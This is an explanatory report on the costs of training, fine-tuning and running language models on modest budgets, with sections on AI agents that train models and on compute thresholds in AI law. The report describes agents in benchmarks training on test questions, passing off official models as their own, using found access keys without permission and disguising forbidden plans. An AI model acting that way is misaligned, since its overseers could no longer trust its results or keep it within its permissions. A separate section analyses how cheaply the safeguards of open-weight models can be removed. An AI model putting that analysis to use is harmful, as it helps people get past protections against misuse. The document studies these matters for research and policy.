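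RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary from June, still lists 1.65 hours as the latest record. Those 13.2 GPU-hours cost $36 at the $2.74 per GPU-hour that EconoTimes gave for completed rentals in October, and $53 at Lambda's list price of $3.99. The record covers only the training steps. Apidog estimates $50 to $100 for the whole process, including the fine-tuning that makes the model a chatbot.

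A repeat of a record-setting run can also score below GPT-2. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three were below GPT-2's.

An older contest, the NanoGPT Speedrun, uses the smallest version of GPT-2 as its target. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that contributors cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds, and that Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds, or about 4 cents of computing. But the last reduction depends on a large lookup table, built from 37 billion tokens of text, that supplies the model with likely next tokens. The 4 cents therefore does not buy a small GPT-2 that works without the table.

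Karpathy writes in *nanochat* (2025) that talking to the model, which costs $40 or $73 to train, is like talking to a kindergartener. One user trained a version with 1.38 billion weights on a single RTX 5090 gaming card and published the scores as *nanochat-d24* (2026). Straight after pretraining, it scored 23.6 percent on MMLU, a four-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing gets 25 percent. Fine-tuning raised this to 35.3 percent, probably in part because the model learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Its score on primary-school maths problems rose from zero to 10.2 percent after fine-tuning, then to 16.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

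### Larger recipes

The smallest budget, $10,000, buys about 110 times the compute of Karpathy's January run. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, spent about a tenth of that, working in the evenings, testing on a gaming card and renting eight B200s for the final 43 hours. The model has 3.8 billion weights, was trained on 65 billion tokens and scored 0.384 on CORE. A 32-layer nanochat model that cost about as much to train on H100s scored 0.310. The final stage of Vergnes's training, which doubled the length of the text passages from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, cost $178 and raised the score from 0.338 to 0.384.

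Vergnes paid about $2.90 per B200-hour, a price that is hard to find now. The same 344 hours would cost $2,400 at Silicon Data's November rate, or $3,300 at the $9.52 per hour given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even at the higher price, $10,000 covers three attempts.

Two older open models have five-figure training costs. TinyLlama (2024) has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. DCLM-1B, from the same year, has 1.4 billion weights and was trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, so it is close to the overtrained model in the first table. The costs below use the reference rate, so nanochat's is higher than the $73 Karpathy paid.

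| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | 1.4 billion | 9 billion | 4.3 x 10^19 | $91 | CORE 0.259 |
| Vergnes' model | 3.8 billion | 65 billion | 1.5 x 10^21 | $3,200 | CORE 0.384 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2.0 x 10^22 | $42,000 | MMLU about 25% |
| DCLM-1B | 1.4 billion | 4.3 trillion | 3.6 x 10^22 | $76,000 | CORE about 0.45, MMLU about 47% |
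| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 x 10^24 | $3.6 million | MMLU about 77% |

TinyLlama did no better than guessing on MMLU, while DCLM-1B, with less than twice the compute, got nearly half the questions right. Most of that difference probably comes from the training text. DCLM compared many ways of filtering web pages and trained the model on the pages chosen by the best one. Anyone can now download those pages, so someone who spends $76,000 today should do somewhat better than DCLM-1B.

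### The free alternative

The last row of the table is Qwen3-8B, which is free to download. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 x 10^24 FLOP (6 x 8 x 10^9 parameters x 36 x 10^12 tokens). That is 37 times the compute that $99,000 buys and 360 times what $10,000 buys. Qwen3-8B is from 2025, and newer free models are better.

Better methods are unlikely to make up for this. The price of GPT-2 performance has fallen fast, but the companies that release free models use the same improvements, often earlier, and apply them to far more compute. Training Chinchilla took 12 times the top budget, and it scored 67.5 percent on MMLU in 2022. A downloadable model with about a ninth as many weights now scores higher. For a general assistant, pretraining from nothing makes no economic sense at these budgets, and the person would do better to download a model and spend the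 money on examples and fine-tuning.

### When starting from random weights makes sense

Research is the clearest reason to pretrain a model from nothing, because a researcher has to control training from the beginning to find out how a dataset, an optimiser or a design change affects what a model learns. A 12-layer nanochat model trains in about five minutes on eight H100s, which costs $2, so $10,000 pays for 5,000 such experiments. Results from small models don't always hold for larger ones, though. The batch size that Karpathy had tuned on a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and one optimiser setting had to be tuned again on a 20-layer model. A careful researcher keeps some money to repeat promising experiments on a larger model.

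Some people also need to know exactly what a model was trained on. Few companies publish the full training data of their open-weight models, and fine-tuning can't reliably remove what a model learned from it. A historian who wants a model with no knowledge of anything after 1914 has to pretrain one on old texts alone, and a publisher that wants a model trained only on text it has licensed has to pretrain its own too. The supply of text may limit these projects more than the budget does, because 126 billion tokens of suitable text can be harder to find than $10,000.

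A third case is data that isn't ordinary text, such as DNA sequences or readings from factory sensors. A language model's weights offer little help with this data, and its tokenizer suits it badly. A model trained from nothing on such data can be small and still useful. Training one with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens costs less than $3.

Pretraining from nothing is unlikely to produce a strong model for a language that existing models handle badly, because the amount of text limits the model's size. Suppose a small language has 500 million tokens of usable text. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model of 25 million weights, far smaller than the smallest GPT-2. Repeating the text several times helps a little. A language with 20 billion tokens supports a model of one billion weights, which would still be weak by current standards.

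### Continued pretraining

For such a language, it is better to download a model and continue its pretraining on raw text, with the same next-token loss as before. The model keeps most of the grammar, facts and reasoning it learned from other languages while it learns the new one. Continued pretraining differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in the data, which is a large amount of running text rather than questions and answers, and every token counts towards the loss.

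Continued pretraining costs the same per token as full fine-tuning, so four passes over the small language's 500 million tokens would cost $200 with an 8-billion-weight model. Even the smallest budget would pay for training on more text than most specialised collections contain. If a lawyer had 10 billion tokens of court judgments, pretraining from nothing at 20 tokens per weight would produce a 500-million-weight model for about $63. Continuing to pretrain Qwen3-8B on the same judgments would cost $1,000 but produce a far better legal model, because it would also have the background knowledge that the judgments leave out.

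Continued pretraining also teaches facts better than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, because a large collection of text tends to repeat the important facts in many wordings. Training all the weights is usually the right choice here, because LoRA performs worse on large amounts of new text.

The main risk is again that the model forgets. Training on ten billion tokens of court judgments will shift its style and knowledge towards the law, and may make it worse at programming or French. Developers usually limit this by mixing in ordinary web text, which costs as much per token to train on as the judgments. They also raise the learning rate gradually, because large adjustments at the start can damage what the model has already learned. It makes sense to test several mixtures on a billion tokens each, at $100 a run, before paying to train on the full collection.

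Even $99,000 of continued pretraining would add less than 3 percent to the compute used to train Qwen3-8B, well below the one third at which a modifier generally counts as the provider of a new model under the EU's guidelines. Starting from the base version, which has had no training as a chatbot, is usually easier than starting from the chat version, because long training on raw text tends to make a chat model less likely to answer questions. The person then has to train the model to answer them, and a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples that does this costs about $2.

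## What it costs to remove a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which are the trained refusals and external filters that a developer adds to stop the model from helping people cause harm. For an open-weight model, this costs a few hundred dollars, far less than the smallest of the three budgets. The result depends mostly on what the model could already do.

### Why safeguards come off so easily

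According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, so it can learn about dangerous subjects along with everything else. The developer then trains it to decline certain requests. This is a shallow change that affects when the model answers but leaves its knowledge in place, so someone who reverses it doesn't have to teach the model anything.

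External filters are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can pass every request through them. A developer can also publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but the filter isn't part of the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also see fundamental limits to how thoroughly a developer can safeguard an open-weight model, in the *International AI Safety Report*.

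### What removal has cost

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that in 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest chat model, for under $200 of compute. In an April 2026 evaluation, researchers reportedly cut the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, which has about fourteen times as many weights, from 100 percent to 5 percent with under $500 of compute and about ten hours of work.

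The price rose far less than the size of the model because Kimi models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, the next version, uses fewer than half as many weights for each token as the Llama model. Toh and Jain say that removing a model's safeguards generally costs a few hundred dollars. A low figure helps their argument for restricting access to the strongest models, but theirs is also consistent with the ordinary price of fine-tuning.

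Ten hours of skilled work at $100 an hour would cost $1,000, twice as much as the computing. The whole project would cost only about $1,500, so $10,000 would pay for six such projects.

Many people wouldn't have to pay even that. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. One person can spend a few hundred dollars to make such a version, and others can then download it. Other models have few effective safeguards to remove. The news site Forkast reports that in government tests of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model whose weights came out in July 2026, the safeguards "did not prevent" the model from attempting to break into simulated systems.

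### Unlocking an ability and adding one

All these prices are for unlocking, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Adding a new ability is much harder.

OpenAI tried both on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is at least ten times the top of the range this report covers.

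Unlocking worked almost completely. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to near 0 percent, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

Extra training meant to add ability substantially raised scores on several biology tests but made little difference in cybersecurity. The biology scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing to answer, which was the reason the released model had scored zero on one test. Even after the extra training, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The original model hadn't refused anything in the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise its scores there. The gain on the hardest cybersecurity problems was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general weaknesses, such as poor time management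 and giving up too soon on promising approaches, which training on cybersecurity problems did little to fix.

Overall, the modified model scored lower on OpenAI's own tests than o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. On outside biology tests, the two were about equal. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model also scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even strong fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level.

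OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited and that better tools might have drawn out more ability. But they did not give rival open-weight models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. I trust the broad finding, that a large budget removed all the safeguards but added little ability in cybersecurity, more than the exact rankings.

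For someone with a five-figure budget, the choice of model therefore matters more than the extra training. Removing refusals from a strong model costs about as much as removing them from a weak one of similar size, but the consequences differ. Tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June, reached step 11. These results are preliminary, with wide margins of error, and nobody was defending the network. Still, Kimi K3's release in July seems to have raised the ability of the best downloadable model by more than OpenAI's extra training raised that of gpt-oss.

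### Tamper resistance as a price

According to Casper and colleagues, a person can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough training on enough data. A developer can make this expensive but can't prevent it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it survives. Researchers often measure it in tokens, which can be converted into a price using the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token.

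Safeguards added after pretraining take little computing to remove, including those meant to erase knowledge as well as block it. Further training has consistently undone them within several hundred adjustments to the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They removed text on biology topics that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. Their stronger filter took out 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

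The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best earlier defences. At the reference rate, this much training costs about $26:

6 x 6.9 x 10^9 x 300 x 10^6 = 1.2 x 10^19 FLOP, or about 9 GPU-hours

The test took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. It took that long because it used only about a tenth of the chips' peak speed. The models withstood this amount of training. A successful attack could cost more, since the test stopped there, or less, since a better attack might need less training.

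The table shows how much training each budget buys on a model of this size. A safeguard would have to withstand at least that much training to exhaust the budget.

| Budget | Tokens of training | Compared with the 300 million tested | Compared with the model's whole original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 115 billion | 380 times | 21% |
| $30,000 | 344 billion | 1,150 times | 63% |
| $99,000 | 1.1 trillion | 3,800 times | 206% |

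Even on a model like Kimi K2.6, 300 million tokens would cost about $120 at the reference rate, a small part of the smallest budget of $10,000.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run a short attack could run a longer one for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing. The research dataset they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make, including the accompanying tests. Nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be, but they suggest that comparable data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing and could use up most of a five-figure budget.

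The study used multiple-choice questions about background knowledge, which are weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood every attack.

### Later results

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confined a model's knowledge of biology to a fixed part of its weights during pretraining, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, compared with 13 million for a defence added after pretraining. Strict filtering of the training data worked equally well. The model had only 254 million weights, so at the reference rate, restoring the knowledge cost 30 cents instead of 4 cents.

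Filtering seems to have a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model ended up as weak on medical text as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Training a model of that size at 20 tokens per weight costs about $820, so about 12 cents of ordinary training would give the same medical ability. This measures how much the model failed to learn, not the cost of restoring it. In a test of restoring the ability, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading defence added after pretraining. Kimi K2.6 has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest of these models, so the trend may not hold that far.

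Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. Judging by the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

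Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made the most serious challenge to *Deep Ignorance* in October 2026. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they retested its models and concluded that their measured resistance may be an artefact that is cheap to undo. Their evidence comes from short runs, but it makes even the $26 figure an uncertain guide to what filtering adds.

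### Is the cost of training afresh a ceiling?

If removing a safeguard cost more than training the same model without it, an attacker would train the model instead. By this argument, no safeguard can raise an attacker's cost above that of the original training run.

For the *Deep Ignorance* models, that ceiling is about $48,000, the cost at the reference rate of the 2.3 x 10^22 FLOP needed to train 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. *Deep Ignorance* demonstrated resistance to attacks costing about 1/1,800 of that, so safeguards could improve a great deal, but even a perfect one would not stop someone with $99,000. For Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger but had far more training, the ceiling is $3.6 million. A safeguard that reached 1 percent of that would cost $36,000 to undo, more than the $30,000 budget.

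The ceiling also falls over time. If training costs keep dropping by a factor of 2.5 a year, as they did for GPT-2's level of performance, the $48,000 cost would fall to about $3,000 in three years, and Qwen3-8B's $3.6 million would fall below $99,000 in about four. Larger models may not follow the same trend.

An attacker who wants to restore one missing subject can probably do it for less than the cost of a full training run, because there is no need to repeat the rest of the training. If the cost were proportional to the 8.4 percent of documents that the filter removed, it would be about $4,000 for the *Deep Ignorance* models. An attacker can also switch to a different model. In a November 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, listed open-weight releases from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found no tamper-resistant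 safeguards in any of them. As long as an equally capable model with ordinary refusals is available, an attacker doesn't need to spend more than the few hundred dollars it takes to unlock that model.

However, this argument is based only on the cost of computing. Training a model from scratch requires the dangerous text too, so expensive data raises the cost of both routes. The $48,000 run would also take 83 days on an eight-chip machine and require more skill than fine-tuning.

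The ceiling also doesn't apply to people who aren't trying to remove safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on unrelated encyclopedia text, the defences added after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models didn't gain knowledge of the dangerous topics. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by mistake.

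## What the compute bill leaves out

The prices so far mostly cover chips and text from other models. A project also takes skill, time, good examples and a way to test the result, and the finished model needs chips to run on. At this scale, money can replace some of these inputs but not all. For the largest models, renting chips to run the model can, within a day, cost more than fine-tuning it did.

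### Running a model with 2.8 trillion weights

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the weights. Each token therefore takes fairly little computation, but different tokens use different weights, so all the weights have to be in GPU memory. Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, and at that size 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes because they also contain scaling factors for the 4-bit numbers and a component that processes images.

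Twenty H100s have just enough memory for these files, but in practice it takes 32, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The software splits every layer evenly across the chips, so the number of chips must divide both the model's 96 attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another) and its layer width of 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32, and the next largest, 16, gives too little memory.

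Newer chips have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives a minimum of 16 B200s and reports that the model barely fits on eight B300s, which are newer still. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to the cloud company Spheron, but that advice is for serving many users.

The table shows how long each budget would keep Kimi K3 running around the clock, with a small model for comparison.

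| Model and chips | Rent per hour | $10,000 lasts | $30,000 lasts | $99,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s at the reference rate | $96 | 4 days | 13 days | 43 days |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s at Hyperstack's spot price | $64 | 7 days | 20 days | 64 days |
| Kimi K3, 16 B200s at $6.94 each | $111 | 4 days | 11 days | 37 days |
| Qwen3-8B, one H100 at the reference rate | $3 | 139 days | 14 months | 3.8 years |

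Running Kimi K3 on rented H100s for a year would cost about $840,000. The $640 fine-tuning run on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of the same size, would pay for about seven hours of that rental.

Having to set the model up again reduces the savings from switching the chips off between uses. Hyperstack needed about 52 minutes and $55 to get the model running on four new machines, mostly because each one had to download all 1.56 terabytes. Deleting the machines also deletes the download, so someone who uses the model for two hours a day and then deletes the machines pays for almost three hours.

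The model also ran slowly on Hyperstack's cluster, which generated 5.8 tokens (about four words) per second for one user and 14 tokens per second for four users together. At $64 an hour, that is roughly $3,100 per million tokens for one user and $1,300 for four. According to the company's log, the cluster had memory for only 140,352 tokens at a time, though the company advertises the model's full one-million-token context.

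The hardware in this quick trial was unsuitable because ordinary Ethernet linked the machines and the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM reached 118 tokens per second for one user. That rose to 370 when a small helper model drafted several tokens at a time for Kimi K3 to check. Even if those chips cost no more than B200s, a single user would pay about $83 per million tokens.

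### Sharing the cost with other users

Tinker charges $25 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so $10,000 buys 400 million. Spent on 32 H100s at the reference rate, with four users at Hyperstack's speed, the same amount buys about 5 million. Tinker can charge so much less because many customers share its chips, which can generate answers for all of them at once.

The person can still use their own version of the model if they trained it with LoRA, because customers with different adapters can share one copy of the original weights. Someone who changed all the weights needs a separate copy in memory, so they have to pay the full rent. For a very large model, this is a stronger reason to choose LoRA than its savings in training.

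A small model is much easier to run. Qwen3-8B fits on one H100 with room to spare, and at the 5,000 tokens per second assumed earlier, running it there costs $0.17 per million tokens, compared with $0.60 on Tinker. But the chip costs $3 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, so renting one is cheaper than Tinker only above 5 million tokens an hour. That is 2,500 answers of 2,000 tokens every hour, and few individuals have enough users for that. In 4-bit form, the weights take up about 4 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run the model without a rented chip.

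### Time, examples and tests

Renting more GPUs at once can shorten a long training run, up to a point. The 33,000 GPU-hours that the largest budget buys take almost six months on eight H100s but three weeks on 64, if a provider has 64 connected GPUs to rent. Reinforcement learning speeds up less, because each step needs the weights from the step before. Anyone who wants to see one experiment's result before choosing the next also has to wait for it.

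When a strong model can write the examples, they cost about 1.5 cents each, by the earlier calculation. Money helps less when the examples are private. A hospital may refuse to sell its case notes at any price, and a model writing imitations has no access to what the real notes contain.

The cost of testing depends on whether a program or a person marks the answers. Qwen3-8B can answer 1,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each for $1.20 on Tinker, and a program can mark them for almost nothing. If a lawyer has to read them instead, at six minutes an answer and $200 an hour, marking costs $20,000 for each version of the model, which is twice the smallest budget.

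Testing fewer answers saves money but makes the score less precise. For a score near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 questions, 7 with 200 and 18 with 30. A lawyer could mark 200 answers for $4,000, but the result wouldn't reliably show an improvement of 5 points. Testing also needs to cover abilities outside the task, since fine-tuning often damages them.

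### AI agents that train models

Skill used to be the hardest of these inputs to replace. A skilled person chooses the method, writes the code and notices when a run has gone wrong. AI agents can now do much of this work on small models.

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave AI agents a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The agents received no starter code or training data. Four models and seven tests made 28 tasks. The agents could not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and another AI model checked for cheating. The researchers compared the results with the official versions, which the models' developers had trained to be assistants.

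Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March, averaging 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the official versions. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0 percent with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Its agents choose methods from a library of over 300 research papers and change one part of the training at a time to tell which change helped. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 percent in Claude Code, a general-purpose programming tool, so TrainExplorer's better organisation of the work added about 7 points.

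| Test | Before training | Opus 4.6, March | *TrainExplorer*, November | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Primary-school maths | 20.4% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Short Python programs | 12.8% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
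| Competition maths | 1.7% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The highest score in these sources is 41.4 percent, for Claude Fable 5 in tests that Moonshot AI ran with a different chip. By that measure, agents have closed 78 percent of the gap between the untrained models and the official versions, up from 36 percent in March. Differences of a few points mean little, though, since Moonshot measured 36.6 percent for its own Kimi K3 and *TrainExplorer* reports 32.0 percent for the same model.

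The average also overstates what the agents achieved, because they trained a separate model for each test, while each official version has to handle all seven tests and many other tasks. Some of the early gain came only from better formatting. The untrained models scored 18.1 percent when the prompt contained a few worked examples, and ten hours of training by Opus 4.6 beat that score by only 5 points. However, the official versions took thousands of GPU-hours to train.

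An agent's attempt at a task costs little. Rank and colleagues put the cost of all 28 tasks at up to $840 for chips and $600 to $750 in fees for Opus 4.6, or at most $57 per task. At that price, $10,000 would pay for 175 attempts.

Agents still make beginners' mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write Python, it started a run on 203,178 examples that was too long to finish in time, and lost almost six hours when the run stopped at 38 percent. It then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, fixed an error in the testing software and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3 percent. The lost time would cost $17 on one H100 and about $550 on 32.

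Cheating by agents is a more serious problem for someone who can't read the code, because they would see only a high score or a bill. Some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded an official version and submitted it as their own. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission.

### Improving an expert's code overnight

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, gives an agent a smaller version of the nanochat pretraining program. According to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from the site Garry's List, the person writes instructions in plain English, and the agent edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent can repeat this about 12 times an hour, or 100 times in a night, for roughly $25 of H100 time plus the agent's fees.

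Agents made 110 changes to nanochat in 12 hours (Bansal, 2026, *Karpathy's Autoresearch*). Changes found this way produced the two fastest nanochat runs described earlier, even though skilled people had already spent months improving the code.

Karpathy did much of the expert's work before the agent in Autoresearch began. He wrote a short program that runs reliably, fixed the length of each experiment at five minutes and chose a single number to improve. Such short runs may favour changes that help only early in training, and the best settings for one type of chip may not suit another. Autoresearch is better evidence that an agent can search for improvements within a well-built experiment than that it can design one.

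### Agents against 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the less familiar task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with the user and giving in to tricks that get around a model's refusals. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on an H200 and shared the result with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

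The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did not eliminate the problem. In two runs, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score on flattering agreement.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because only they could learn from their results. Their score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

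An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus about $720 for five chips at the reference rate and the cost of the tests. That is less than the $2,400 for a researcher to spend eight hours on each of two ideas. A $10,000 budget would cover about 67 hours of a researcher's time, leaving nothing for computing.

Here too, some agents cheated. After each run, a monitoring program read the agents' full records of their work, including their reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents had imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. An individual would need to check agents' work in a similar way.

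All of this relies on tests that people had already designed and checked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such tests, so agents can produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. An individual who wants a model to give good legal advice has the same problem. An agent can raise the score that another model gives the advice, but someone who knows the law still has to check whether the advice has improved.

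### Which estimates still assume an expert

Fine-tuning a small model at the prices given no longer requires an expert, as long as a program can mark the answers. Each attempt costs $57, so a beginner can let an agent try repeatedly and keep the best result, after checking it on questions the agent has never seen. Agents already generate the training data for such tasks, so that doesn't require an expert either. There is less evidence that agents can replace an expert in reinforcement learning. *TrainExplorer* notes that agents tend to stay with the first familiar method they try, such as fine-tuning on examples.

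For very large models, the engineering skill needed depends on where the training runs. Training at Tinker's prices requires none, because Thinking Machines' engineers have already done that work. Getting the lower prices for training a trillion-weight model on rented chips does require it. In the earlier example, better code made training more than fifty times as fast on the same hardware. No agent described here has worked on a trillion-weight model.

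Small pretraining runs need little skill now, because anyone can copy the nanochat code and have an agent adjust it. A single run that costs $30,000 or more still needs an expert, because it lasts weeks or months and the person can't afford to repeat it. By contrast, the agents in *PostTrainBench* had ten hours and could start again after a failure.

Removing safeguards takes little skill because, for thousands of models, someone has already done the ten hours of skilled work included in the earlier estimate and published the result. Adding a dangerous ability that the original model lacks still takes expert help, mainly to get the right data and to judge whether the model's answers would work.

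## Whether compute thresholds reach an individual

Several laws on advanced AI place extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Each threshold can be converted to a dollar cost at the reference rate. Only the lowest, in the EU, costs little enough to concern an individual. Removing a model's safeguards takes far too little compute to reach any of the thresholds.

### The thresholds and the duties above them

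| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Cost at the reference rate | Compared with the $99,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 | $210,000 | 2 times |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | $21 million | 210 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $210 million | 2,100 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $210 million | 2,100 times |

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for these models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only an indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training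 took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold could be general-purpose if it could do many different tasks well. The threshold was still 10^23 after the EU amended the Act this summer, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. Someone who releases the model under a free and open licence, and makes no money from it, generally needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

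The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore carries "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. An open licence doesn't remove these duties. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far its AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

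California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer who passes only the compute threshold has lighter disclosure duties, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53.

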